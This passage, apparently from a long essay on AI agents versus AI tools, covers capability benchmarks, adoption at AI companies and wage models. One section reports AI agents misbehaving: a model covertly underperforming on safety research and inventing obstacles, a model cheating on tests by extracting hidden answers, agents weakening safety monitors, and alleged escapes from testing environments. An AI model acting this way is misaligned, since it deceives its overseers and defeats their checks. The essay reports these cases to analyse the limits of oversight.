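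Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, build a theory of the whole economy around this problem. They expect the cost of automating a task to keep falling as computing gets cheaper, but the cost of verifying the result to fall much less because it depends on human time. They say this explains why AI first spread to chat, images and short pieces of code, which people can check in seconds. In what they call the "Runaway Risk Zone", automation is cheap but checking is unaffordable, so firms have a private incentive to use unchecked agents and leave others with part of the risk. A second AI could do the checking, but it may miss the same errors as the first.

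The theory also implies that people could become less able to check automated work. Junior staff learn to recognise errors by doing routine work, so a firm that automates that work may have nobody competent to check it in 20 years. This is a prediction from a model, and firms could train people in other ways, such as on simulated cases. But a firm that pays for the training may lose the trained checker to a competitor that didn't.

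Rare but very costly errors make human checks worthwhile for longer than average results would suggest. The third column assumes that the firm knows its AI errs once in 1,000 returns. To be 95% confident that the rate is no higher, it would need about 3,000 returns in a row without an error. If one error could cost $10 million, the same $200 check would be worth paying for until the error rate fell below one in 40,000, and the firm would need about 120,000 returns in a row without an error to show that the rate was that low. Few firms file so many, and a new version of the AI could make the old record useless. Gwern accepts that law, fear of extreme losses and the risk of many systems failing together could slow or stop the adoption of agents, but he expects the pressure to adopt them to remain.

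Some customers who want a responsible person want compensation if something goes wrong, which a company or insurer can promise without a person examining the case. Catalini and colleagues expect such guarantees to become a business, which they call "Liability-as-a-Service". Other customers want a person's attention, as a patient might when choosing between two cancer treatments. Only the demand for attention reliably creates work for people. A law that requires a signature creates less work, because one accountant can sign thousands of tax returns.

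Together these tests suggest where each kind of AI should win.

| Work | What decides it | Likely winner |
|---|---|---|
| High-frequency trading, online advertising auctions | Opportunities vanish before a person can react | Agents |
| Routine bookkeeping, small refunds, video recommendations | Single errors are cheap | Agents, with spot checks |
| Software with thorough automatic tests | Checking is cheap and needs few people | Agents, with people accepting major changes |
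| Cancer treatment, major surgery | Errors are irreversible and patients want a doctor | Tools |
| Court judgments, company audits | The law and the public want someone to answer for the result | Tools, though perhaps with few people |
| Hiring, complex tax strategy, military targeting | Checking is hard and outsiders bear much of the harm | Agents, even where tools would be better |

YouTube is an example of the second row. It replaced a system that predicted the next video a person would watch with one that learned from the later effects of its recommendations, and a lead researcher called the result the site's largest improvement from a single launch in two years. The last row is the most troubling. Gwern reports that the US Air Force struggled to hire and keep enough people to oversee its drones, and sees signs that the workload was turning the overseers it had into rubber stamps. Here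 a firm or an army can gain from a choice that leaves everyone else worse off, which is the usual argument for deciding collectively.

### Keeping AI as an adviser

In his op-ed *Two Models for Agentic AI* (2025), the Nobel-winning economist Daron Acemoglu argues that the technology industry should build "AI as adviser" rather than autonomous AI, which is roughly the distinction between tool AI and agent AI. He thinks people learn and find purpose by making decisions, and that an industry devoted to autonomous agents would automate more jobs and end any hope of widely shared prosperity.

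Acemoglu's most original argument concerns bargaining. Suppose a component costs its seller $60 to make and is worth $100 to a buyer. Two people might settle on $80 and each gain $20. Now the buyer sends an agent with a reputation for never paying more than $61. If the seller has no other customer, it takes the $61, and the buyer gains $39. If the seller then gets an agent that refuses anything below $99, there is no sale and neither side gains anything. Acemoglu compares this to the game of chicken, in which two drivers race toward each other and the first to swerve loses. An AI trained to win would never swerve. A tool might give a human buyer the same uncompromising advice, but the buyer could decide not to follow it.

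Developers would first have to build advisers, and employers would have to buy them. Both would give up the time that delegation saves and some of the extra output of systems that work alone. The bargaining example also shows how competition could defeat the proposal. Against a human negotiator, the stubborn agent raises the buyer's gain from $20 to $39, so each company has a reason to get one before the other does. Some outside rule would have to make restraint profitable, and the op-ed doesn't propose one. It also assumes that companies will train their agents to be stubborn, but a company that loses enough deals might train them to compromise.

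Acemoglu's case does not depend on AI being weak. He told Fortune (2026) that you must "have your head in the sand" if you still think AI only strings words together without understanding. Even so, he worries about job losses.

### Designing for collaboration

The economist David Autor and the Google executive James Manyika appeal more to self-interest. In *A Better Way to Think About AI* (2025), they separate automation tools, such as lifts and automatic gearboxes, from collaboration tools, such as stethoscopes and chainsaws, which are useful only to people with some skill. Automation has to work almost perfectly because nobody is ready to step in, while a stethoscope can help a doctor even if it is far from perfect. They argue that automation that falls short is usually worse than a tool designed to help from the start.

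Autor and Manyika's main warning is the crash of Air France Flight 447 in 2009. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors and the autopilot switched itself off. The pilots, who had little recent practice at flying by hand, faced at least 19 warning messages and put a sound aircraft into a stall. Autor and Manyika prefer the head-up display, which projects flight data into the pilot's line of sight while the pilot keeps flying. They report that airlines have had fewer tail strikes and burst tyres with these displays than with automatic landing. Gwern draws the opposite lesson from aviation. He writes that human error now causes the overwhelming majority of accidents, and that it isn't clear a human pilot makes flying safer. All three agree that a bored supervisor is dangerous, but they disagree on whether to give the supervisor more to do or remove the job.

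Evidence from medicine can also be read both ways. In one experiment that Autor and Manyika describe, radiologists used an AI tool that was more accurate than two-thirds of them, yet on average they did no better with it. They often overruled its confident predictions and deferred to its uncertain ones. Autor and Manyika blame the tool's design, because it could not explain its predictions or use a patient's history. But if the tool reads scans more accurately than most radiologists, and they cannot tell when to trust it, a hospital might decide to use the tool alone.

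In a study of 2,133 difficult diagnoses, doctors who reviewed AI suggestions were right in about 85% more cases than doctors alone, and in 15% to 20% more than AI alone, because the doctors and the AI caught some of each other's mistakes. This is good evidence that a person could add something to the AI models in that study. In chess, teams of people and computers also beat computers alone, but only for a while, so we can't infer from the study how long the advantage will last.

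Under this proposal, designers would build systems that show their reasoning and uncertainty, and employers would keep their staff in practice, giving up some labour savings and paying for training. No government has to force them as long as collaboration gives better results. Competition could still defeat the proposal, because firms can profit from a worse service if it is cheap enough. Autor and Manyika mention self-checkout lines and computerised airline phone lines as automation that isn't necessarily better than the people it replaced. Their reasoning also favours automating a task if AI becomes nearly flawless at it, though they did not expect AI to be ready for that in a meaningful sense for most of the next decade.

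### Barring the combination

In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), the physicist Anthony Aguirre proposes using the law to prevent systems that combine high autonomy, broad generality and high intelligence, at least until developers can show that such systems are controllable. Developers could still build systems with one or two of these properties, though those with two would need careful management. A self-driving car, for example, is autonomous but narrow, and a highly intelligent general adviser that takes no actions lacks autonomy.

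Under the proposal, governments would cap the computing that goes into any AI model at 10²⁷ operations, more than any system had used when Aguirre wrote, and the speed at which models run at 10²⁰ operations per second. The limits are mainly meant to stop runaway progress to superintelligence. For systems near the forbidden combination, developers would face strict liability, meaning they would pay for harm even without proof of negligence, and executives could in some cases face criminal charges. A developer could escape the strictest rules by showing that a system was weak, narrow, passive or safe. Regulators would also issue licences, with tougher conditions for more capable systems.

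Aguirre thinks governments could enforce the caps because only a few companies make advanced AI chips and the machines that produce them. Chips could report their location, block connections to unapproved chips, or stop working when a licence expires. But at a minimum, the United States and China would each have to decide not to build superintelligence, and then agree on how to verify each other's compliance.

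The proposal would affect more than company profits. In *Engineering the future*, a chapter from the proposal's website, Aguirre accepts that cures for diseases would take longer and calls this "a real cost". He argues that human researchers with good tools could still achieve most of what people want, and that waiting keeps the option of building more powerful systems later.

A country that thought it could control such a system would have a strong reason to cheat, since it might gain a decisive military or economic lead. Aguirre answers that the AI would end up with this power, not the country that won the race. If leaders believe him, abstaining is in their own interest, and the treaty is needed only to reassure them that other countries will abstain too. Otherwise, it has to restrain governments that expect to win.

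Technical progress would also weaken the caps. Aguirre cites a study that found the computing needed for a given level of image recognition fell by a factor of 2.5 each year. If the most capable systems became more efficient at the same rate, one that needs 10²⁷ operations today would need about 10²⁵ after five years, roughly a hundredth as many. Governments would have to keep lowering the limit and inspecting smaller groups of chips, or switch to rules based on what systems can do.

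Even if every government complied, the proposal would protect human control better than it would protect jobs. Aguirre expects fewer agents that replace whole jobs, but still thinks AI will probably displace huge numbers of workers over several years, and suggests a basic income or shared ownership of assets in response. An agent that only keeps books and files tax returns is autonomous but narrow, so an accounting firm could probably still replace its accountants with one.

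## How much AI systems do on their own in late 2026

A firm can replace its accountants with a narrow agent only if the agent can do their job. In early 2025, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, predicted that the first agents might "join the workforce" that year. At the start of 2026, Cal Newport, a computer scientist who writes about technology and work, replied in *Why Didn’t AI “Join the Workforce” in 2025?* that nobody yet knew how to build these digital employees. He thought agents could do little outside programming. ChatGPT Agent, for example, had spent 14 minutes failing to select a value from a drop-down menu on a property website. Newport was tired of predictions and wanted people to react to what AI could actually do. That is a fair standard, and agents can do much more now than when he proposed it.

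### Whole projects

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests agents on 240 complete freelance projects in fields such as architecture, game development, product design and data analysis. Each project comes with a written brief, the necessary files, and a professional's finished work. The median project took the professional 11.5 hours and cost $200, though a few took more than 100 hours or cost over $10,000.

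An agent receives the brief and the files. Human evaluators then compare its work with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass. An earlier approach used detailed checklists, but a design could meet every item and still look unprofessional.

In October 2025 the best agent had a rate of 2.5%, or about six of the 230 private projects used for scoring. Anthropic reports a rate of 41.3%, or about 95 projects, for Claude Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra each scored about 21%.

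The rate weights every project equally, whatever its price. If all 95 successes came from the cheaper half, they would be worth at most about $19,000 of the roughly $144,000 that the professionals charged for the whole set. The test also begins after somebody has decided what to make. Mazeika and colleagues left out physical work and projects that require dealing with other people, so the test doesn't include clients who change their minds halfway through. The index is therefore a good measure of how autonomously AI systems execute a project, but it covers only part of a freelancer's job.

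### Longer tasks

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures how long a task can be before agents start to fail at it. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR records how long skilled people take to successfully complete tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It then runs an agent several times on each task and fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human time. The agent's "50% time horizon" is the human time at which the predicted chance is 50%. It measures the difficulty of the tasks rather than the agent's working time. An agent with an eight-hour horizon usually finishes an eight-hour task much faster than a person would.

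*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) updated METR's measurements. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the length of tasks they can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months. At that pace, it grows about tenfold in a year.

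Even some people who follow these measurements closely expected slower progress. In January Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, guessed that the longest horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of 2026, and gave a one-in-five chance that it would exceed about 40 hours. By March Claude Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours, and Cotra wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that her software forecasts already felt much too conservative.

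The trend in time horizons is more certain than any single estimate. Plausible values for Opus 4.6 ranged from 5.3 to 66 hours, and METR mostly has to estimate how long people would need for the longest tasks. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% under different assumptions. The horizons themselves could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 40-hour horizon could be anywhere from 17 to 92 hours.

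Some tenfold increases in task length are also harder for AI to achieve than others. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) used 228 tasks and 26 AI systems to estimate how a task's difficulty for AI rises with the time it takes a human. Difficulty hardly rises between two and 30 minutes. Going from three-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks was therefore much easier than going from 30-minute tasks to five-hour tasks.

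### What a 50% success rate hides

METR's curve has roughly the form

P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

where P is the chance of success, t is the time a task takes a person, h is the 50% horizon, and β describes how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Suppose h is 40 hours and β is 1. The agent then has a 50% chance on a week-long task, 80% on a ten-hour task, and 99% on a task of 24 minutes. An accounting firm that could accept only one failure in 100, and had no cheap way to catch failures, would have to limit this agent to very short jobs.

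METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because measuring them would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result.

A 50% chance of success can also mean either that an agent fails on predictable tasks or that it might fail on any task, the same difference Narayanan draws between two bookkeeping agents handling invoices. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

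If a firm can check answers with automatic tests, it can rerun an agent on tasks the agent sometimes gets right. Four independent attempts with a 50% chance each will produce at least one success about 94% of the time. Rerunning doesn't help if the agent always fails the task, or if nobody can recognise a correct answer without redoing the work.

METR's human times come from people who are new to the task, much like a new hire or an outside contractor. An accountant who has handled the same client for ten years might need much less time. METR's standard tasks are also self-contained, with precise instructions and automatic scoring. In other work, METR found that agents did substantially worse when people judged the whole result.

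### Work that nobody designed as a test

EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports OpenAI's estimates of how often agents finish its researchers' tasks without human intervention. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the estimated rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. Agents did best at watching training runs for problems, with a 79% success rate, compared with 25% for writing the code that runs finished models for users. OpenAI warns that researchers may have changed what they assign to agents, so better models may not explain the whole increase.

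Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares company data from OpenAI and Google with forecasts based on METR's chart. In the company data, agents reach 80% success only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment, and about nine minutes at Google. The METR-based estimates for the same models are about nine hours for OpenAI's and six hours for Google's, which are 33 and 41 times as long. Naam concludes that the forecasts greatly overstate what AI can do in practice.

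That is a good reason not to take "a week's worth of work" literally. But researchers probably give better agents harder and vaguer tasks, which would hold down the success rate even as the agents improve. Some researchers may also step in because they changed their minds, not because the agent failed. And 35% is low, but it is almost three times the rate of seven months earlier.

Agents are weakest where success depends on judgement. METR asked models to design new tests of AI for its researchers to use, and its staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning has driven much of the progress in coding and mathematics because a computer can check the answers, and it is harder to apply where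 success is vague or slow to appear. Models are improving even on these tasks. METR rated the best designs "clearly below the bar" a year ago, and now rates those of Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar". There are too few of these tasks to show how fast models will keep improving.

### Inside the AI companies

AI companies use agents more heavily than anyone else. Anthropic reported in a securities filing that its engineers increasingly direct and review Claude's work instead of writing code line by line (Infobae, *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September*, 2026). Each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024.

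METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) tried to estimate AI's effect on research as a whole, not just on the amount of code written. According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and AI probably accounts for most of the increase. Amdahl's law would predict this kind of gap between a 45-fold increase in code and a twofold increase in the pace of progress if writing code was only one part of the work. Outsiders can't check the estimate properly because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that it could help competitors.

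Anthropic also estimates that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic's own models produced the ratings behind this figure, so it would be too high if they overrated Claude's contribution. Claude worked under human supervision throughout, and "led" means that it had a large role in carrying out the work, not that it had authority over what Anthropic researches.

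OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announces that the company has built a "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still choose the research priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to release a model. The success rates for shorter tasks suggest that the intern often needs help. In October the median researcher's agent use would have cost $2,400 a day at list prices, or $600,000 over 250 working days.

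Use of AI agents has spread beyond programmers. In June, OpenAI's *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone* (2026) reported that Codex, the company's main agent product, had more than five million weekly users. About a fifth were not developers, and they used it for reports, spreadsheets, presentations and contracts. Newport had said that other office work lacked a counterpart to coding agents, and Codex is now close to being one.

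People are also delegating more work to agents. *The Shift to Agentic AI*, by Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, found that more than 10% of Codex users run three or more agents at the same time at some point each week. They can hardly follow every step. The share of individual users who submitted at least one task that would take an experienced person more than eight hours rose nearly tenfold in the first half of 2026. But a request shows only what people hope an agent can do, and the paper's headline figures don't show how many of these tasks succeeded. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI says 98% of its employees now use Codex agents*, points out that all the data come from OpenAI, and two of the paper's university authors worked on it as paid contractors for the company.

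### Agents that don't do as they are told

A capable agent may still not do what its user asked. OpenAI's *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra sometimes held back. After seeing it abandon working solutions and invent obstacles, staff gave it matched coding tasks, presenting some as safety research and others as research to make AI more capable. It completed about 10% of the graded items in the safety version and about 16% in the other, without mentioning that it was doing worse work. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed essentially no gap.

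The drop was linked to the model's ethical doubts about the work. For many of the tasks, such as teaching models to evade monitoring, OpenAI thinks an open refusal would arguably have been right. In a limited way, the model departed from its user's goal, though the finding doesn't show that it had a long-term plan of its own. The departure was hard to see because even the better result was only 16%, so a single poor result would have looked like an ordinary failure. OpenAI's monitors mostly missed the behaviour, and the company had to compare matched tasks to measure it. When an agent hides its shortfall, a human checker catches a smaller share of the errors.

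Cheating raises a similar problem. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run on its standard setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. Its time horizon is about 11 hours if METR counts cheating as failure, 71 hours if it discards those attempts, and more than 270 hours if it counts them as successes. METR considers none of these figures robust. An employer could mistake this kind of cheating for completed work.

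Some of the misconduct has gone beyond test scores. In October, according to EconoTimes, OpenAI reported that two internal coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behaviour. In November, California sued the company, alleging that agents had escaped their testing environments at least 80 times. METR was somewhat reassured that OpenAI had caught and shared incidents involving GPT-5.6 Sol, but warned that later models might learn to misbehave without getting caught.

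### Goals and money of their own

None of this makes an AI system economically independent, and there is little evidence of such independence beyond experiments such as Automaton and Spore.fun. Qu and colleagues describe four levels of independence. An agent at the lowest level uses accounts and computing supplied by a sponsor, who can shut it down. At the second level, the agent covers its own costs, but the company that hosts it can still close its account, however much money it has. A third-level agent copies itself to new servers faster than anyone removes the copies. A fully independent agent also revises its own strategy and code as conditions change.

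An ordinary coding agent is at the lowest level, however long it works without help. The self-funding projects are attempts to reach the second level. Qu and colleagues cite a model that costs about a dollar an hour to run in some configurations. At that rate, running it all week would cost about $168, so an agent that earned $200 a week from blog posts would have about $32 left for servers, tools and other expenses.

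An agent can now complete 41% of the projects in the Remote Labor Index, far above the 2.5% score that Qu and colleagues cited in April as evidence that agents struggled to do paid work. But that agent might not earn what freelancers earned for the same projects. It would also have to find clients, persuade them to trust it and collect payment, which the index doesn't test. Clients could also rent the same model themselves, so if the computing for a $200 project cost $10, a self-employed agent could not charge much more than $10 for long.

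### The tool forecast so far

Narayanan and Kapoor have been right so far that people set the goals. Even at the companies that have delegated the most to AI, people choose the projects, own the accounts and decide what to release. OpenAI's figures also fit their warning that AI systems would succeed on tests before they could work reliably. The cases of cheating support their view that an agent needs external limits, but also suggest that those limits may not be easy to enforce.

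The joint statement of late 2025 expected that agents would be able to work alone only for short periods until strong AGI, and this part of its forecast has done worst. Within a year, agents were finishing, without human intervention, about a third of research tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Newport was mostly right about 2025, but his post was a poor guide to even the next six months.

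Narayanan told Cotra that AI systems leading teams is one of the developments that would change his views. Claude's share of Anthropic's research is a step toward that, but the company's figures don't indicate that Claude controls budgets or staff.

It is less clear whether directing and checking agents will keep many people employed. In a survey for OpenAI's November report, the median researcher said they would give up 40% of their team's headcount, or 30% of its computing power, to keep the best coding agents. The question was hypothetical, so the answers are weak evidence about hiring, but they fit poorly with the idea that better agents will mainly create a need for more people to direct them.

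## Who earns more when AI advises and when it works alone

OpenAI's researchers would give up colleagues to keep their coding agents, but we can't tell from that what the remaining researchers would earn, or what the others would earn elsewhere. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy*, Ide and Talamàs (2025) built an economic model to work out who gains when AI joins a firm. If the AI can only advise, the least knowledgeable people gain most, but if it can also work alone, the most knowledgeable do. The wages in the model come from fairly simple arithmetic, which shows why the gains differ.

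### Workers and solvers

In the model, each worker takes on one job, such as preparing a client's tax return. Every job contains one problem, whose difficulty is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1 and isn't known in advance. A person with knowledge z can solve any problem up to difficulty z, so z is the share of problems they can solve. A solved problem produces one unit of output, and an unsolved one produces nothing.

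A worker who gets stuck can ask a more knowledgeable colleague, the solver. Each request takes up a fraction h of the solver's time, even if the solver doesn't know the answer either. Workers with knowledge z get stuck on a fraction 1 − z of their jobs, so each of them uses h(1 − z) of a solver's time. One solver can therefore support

n(z) = 1 / [h(1 − z)]

workers. If h is 0.5, a solver can support two workers who can solve nothing alone, four who can solve half of their problems, or about 13 who can solve 85%.

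With help from a solver of knowledge s, each worker produces s on average. Firms compete for staff until they make no profit, so the solver earns whatever remains after the workers' pay:

w(s) = n(z)[s − w(z)].

Suppose knowledge is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and h is 0.5. Before AI, people with knowledge below about 0.76 become workers and the rest become solvers, with the best solvers helping the best workers. The most knowledgeable person earns about 1.58. The least knowledgeable person can't solve any problems alone but still earns about 0.36, because solvers need workers to carry out the jobs.

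### An AI that can do the work

Ide and Talamàs add AI as computing capacity that firms can turn into agents. Every agent has the same knowledge, z_AI, and uses one unit of compute. An autonomous agent can be a worker or a solver, just as a person with that much knowledge can.

They assume that compute is so plentiful compared with people's time that some agents have to work unaided. An unaided agent produces z_AI on average, and competition between firms pushes the rent for a unit of compute to that amount.

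The other wages follow from this price. A worker with an AI solver produces z_AI but uses 1/n(z) of an agent's time, which costs z_AI/n(z). The worker therefore earns

z_AI(1 − 1/n(z)).

A person who directs AI agents supports n(z_AI) of them. Each agent produces z, the person's own knowledge, and costs z_AI to rent. The person therefore earns

n(z_AI)(z − z_AI).

Now suppose the AI can solve 85% of problems. The least knowledgeable person uses half of an AI solver's time and earns 0.85 × 0.5, or about 0.43, up from 0.36 before AI. The most knowledgeable person directs about 13 agents, adds 0.15 to the output of each, and earns 2.00, up from 1.58.

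The people in between, with knowledge from about 0.63 to 0.95, earn less than before. They are nearly a third of the population and include most of the people who used to be solvers. A person who knows exactly as much as the AI used to earn about 1.00 and now earns 0.85, because a firm can rent an agent that does the same work for that price.

### An AI that can only advise

If the same AI can answer questions but can't take on jobs, it is useful only when a person asks for help. Most of the compute then goes unused, and competition pushes its price to zero. A worker with an AI solver still produces 0.85 and now keeps all of it.

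The least knowledgeable person therefore earns 0.85, twice as much as with the autonomous AI. Everyone else who relies on the AI, nearly three quarters of the population, earns the same. A person who can solve 70% of problems earns no more than one who can solve none, because the AI can solve every problem either of them can. In the model, the AI adviser reduces inequality partly by removing the market value of ordinary expertise, as route planners did with taxi drivers' knowledge of the streets.

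The best solvers lose their old customers to the AI. They can still help people with problems the AI can't solve, but those people could earn 0.85 with free advice, so they won't accept much less from a human solver's firm. The most knowledgeable person's pay falls from 1.58 to about 1.24.

### When the AI is weaker

Ide and Talamàs call an AI "basic" if it knows only as much as the people who were workers before it arrived, and "advanced" if it knows as much as the people who were solvers. Their example of a basic AI can solve 42.5% of problems. The table applies their equations to both kinds of AI, still assuming that knowledge is evenly spread and h is 0.5.

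| | Least knowledgeable (z = 0) | Middle (z = 0.5) | Most knowledgeable (z = 1) | Who earns less than before AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 0.36 | 0.62 | 1.58 | |
| Basic AI, advice only | 0.43 | 0.63 | 1.56 | People above 0.77 |
| Basic AI, can work alone | 0.27 | 0.50 | 2.00 | People below 0.61 |
| Advanced AI, advice only | 0.85 | 0.85 | 1.24 | People above 0.80 |
| Advanced AI, can work alone | 0.43 | 0.64 | 2.00 | People between 0.63 and 0.95 |

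The basic autonomous AI is the worst case for most people. It isn't good enough to help many of them, but it competes with them for help from the best problem solvers, who would rather direct cheap AI agents. The least knowledgeable now get help from someone who can solve 53% of problems, down from 76%, and their pay falls by a quarter. Overall, 61% of people earn less than before.

Some anecdotal evidence supports this part of the model. Ide and Talamàs cite research on investment banks in which junior analysts became more distant from senior partners as AI took over the tasks that had brought them together. By contrast, a survey of merger lawyers found that AI had taken over document review and let junior lawyers move on to harder work. The model also predicts this, because a basic autonomous AI moves the most knowledgeable workers into problem-solving.

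The best agents score 41% on the Remote Labor Index. If that is even a rough guide to z_AI, today's agents are closer to the basic case than the advanced one. The comparison is loose, because the index covers only some kinds of project and nobody has measured the level of knowledge that separates workers from solvers. That level is higher in countries where people know more or can communicate more easily, so the same AI can be basic in a rich country and advanced in a poorer one.

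### More output, but not more pay

Autonomous AI produces more because it uses compute that would otherwise sit idle. Suppose there are three units of compute per person, enough to satisfy the assumption that compute is plentiful. The model then gives these figures for the advanced AI.

| Per person | Before AI | Advice only | Can work alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 0.69 | 0.87 | 3.26 |
| Average pay | 0.69 | 0.87 | 0.71 |
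| Income from compute | 0 | 0 | 2.55 |
| Labour share | 100% | 100% | 22% |

AI advisers use only about 0.23 of the three units because people have limited time to ask them questions. If agents can also work alone, firms use all three units and total output is almost four times as large.

Ide and Talamàs describe the choice between the two kinds of AI as a trade-off between output and inequality. In this example, a government that restricted AI to advice would reduce output by nearly three quarters but make pay much more equal. It would also raise average pay from 0.71 to 0.87. Ide and Talamàs prove more generally that when AI can only advise, the market outcome gives people the largest possible total income from work.

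Almost all the extra output goes to the owners of compute. Each additional unit of compute adds 0.85 to output and nothing to anyone's pay. If everyone owned an equal share of compute, even the least knowledgeable person would receive 0.43 in pay and 2.55 from compute, far more than the 0.85 they could earn with an AI adviser. Restricting AI to advising looks attractive only if most people own little or no compute.

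### When the AI knows nearly everything

The most knowledgeable person earns 2.00 with either autonomous AI because, for someone who can solve every problem, the wage formula reduces to 1/h. A better AI gets stuck less often, so this person can direct more agents but adds less to each one, and the two effects cancel exactly.

As AI becomes more capable, the number of experts who gain from directing it shrinks quickly. About one person in 20 knows enough to gain from directing an AI that can solve 85% of problems, but only about one in 500 does when the AI can solve 99%.

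The gain disappears at z_AI = 1, because agents never get stuck and nobody needs to direct them. An agent costs 1, so a firm has no reason to pay a person more than that for the same work. The most knowledgeable person's pay drops from 2.00 to 1.00, well below the 1.58 before AI. Ide and Talamàs prove that the most knowledgeable people always lose in this case. The top expert still earns 2.00 when agents can solve 99.9% of problems, so high pay for the best experts doesn't show that they will stay valuable.

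### How much depends on the assumptions

The results depend on abundant compute, an assumption Ide and Talamàs defend by pointing out that AI models work 10 to 100 times faster than people. Compute is not free, as the cost of OpenAI's research agents shows, but the main result doesn't require a price of exactly zero. If a unit of compute cost 0.2, the least knowledgeable would still earn 0.75 with an advice-only AI, compared with 0.43 if the AI could work alone. Ide and Talamàs also examine much scarcer compute and find that their results hold with some qualifications.

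The assumption that work never runs out matters more. In the main model, nobody is unemployed because there are more jobs than people and agents together can fill. Ide and Talamàs also consider an economy with so much compute that jobs run out. Everyone who knows less than the AI then becomes unemployed, which in the advanced example would be 85% of people. The accounting firm faced the same problem on a small scale when its clients wanted no more bookkeeping than before.

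Every AI agent in the model has the same knowledge. Ide and Talamàs argue that firms will rent compute only for the best AI, although a weaker one can stay in use if it needs much less compute. A bigger simplification is that the model measures everyone's knowledge with a single number, so a person who knows less than the AI can never help it. Real AI systems are better at some tasks than others, and an accountant may have information about a long-standing client that no AI system has. That accountant could still help an AI that is better at most of the job, so the model probably overstates the losses of people in the middle.

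The model also assumes that agents can detect when they are stuck, so it overstates the profit from directing them. An expert can support 13 agents only because each agent asks for help with just the 15% of problems it can't solve. If the agents failed without noticing, or hid their failures, the expert would have to check every job. With h at 0.5, the expert would have time for only two agents and would earn 2 × 0.15, or 0.30, compared with 1.00 from working alone. Much of the model's reward for expertise therefore depends on agents reporting their failures, which today's agents don't reliably do.

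Who gains also depends on competition. In Ide and Talamàs's model, all firms can use the AI on equal terms, and none makes a profit. A supplier without serious rivals could charge for the AI's advice and keep much of what the least knowledgeable people would otherwise gain. The model also treats people's knowledge as fixed, so it doesn't account for people losing skills by relying on AI, or for juniors missing the routine work from which solvers used to learn.

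### What happens to skill gaps

The evidence on advice fits the model fairly well. Ide and Talamàs point to a study by Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond of a large company's customer support staff, who received an AI assistant that suggested replies during conversations. The assistant made the less skilled staff significantly more productive and did little for the experienced ones. In another experiment, people judged whether strangers in photographs looked older than 21, and AI again did more for those who were worse at the task.

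Such studies can identify AI as the cause because they compare people who have the AI with similar people who don't, or don't yet. But they measure how well people do a task, while the model is about pay. When its weakest staff improve, a company can keep the benefit instead of raising their pay, and it might also decide that it needs fewer of them.

The same kind of work can also go to an AI that acts alone. Ide and Talamàs give the example of Klarna, a payments company that used OpenAI's models to automate more than 700 customer service jobs. In *Agentic Inequality*, Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues (2026) note that researchers found the gains for less experienced workers where people used AI as a tool. They warn that it is far from clear whether those gains would last if agents managed whole processes.

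Good evidence on autonomous AI is harder to find. Ide and Talamàs cite job advertisement data showing that openings for low-level office work fell after ChatGPT's release while openings for executives rose. A basic autonomous AI would have this effect, but high interest rates at the time could also have contributed. An early-2025 version of their paper also relied on Aidan Toner-Rodgers's study of materials scientists, which reported that the best scientists gained most from an AI that generated ideas. MIT, where Toner-Rodgers was a student, has since said it has no confidence in the study's data, so the study should not be used as evidence.

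The most direct evidence on how chatbots affect pay comes from Denmark. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of chatbot use to official records of workers' earnings and hours, and found no significant effect on either. Some employers encouraged chatbot use and others didn't, which helped the researchers separate the effect of AI from other changes in the economy. Their surveys date from 2023 and 2024, so they provide little evidence about agents. But the findings are evidence against the large pay rises from AI advice in the model, at least in the short run.

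### Young workers in exposed jobs

In the United States, the clearest change is in hiring. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used payroll records from ADP, which processes wages for other firms, to track between 3.5 and 5 million employees each month at the same set of firms from January 2021 to June 2026. They ranked occupations by how much of the work AI could affect.

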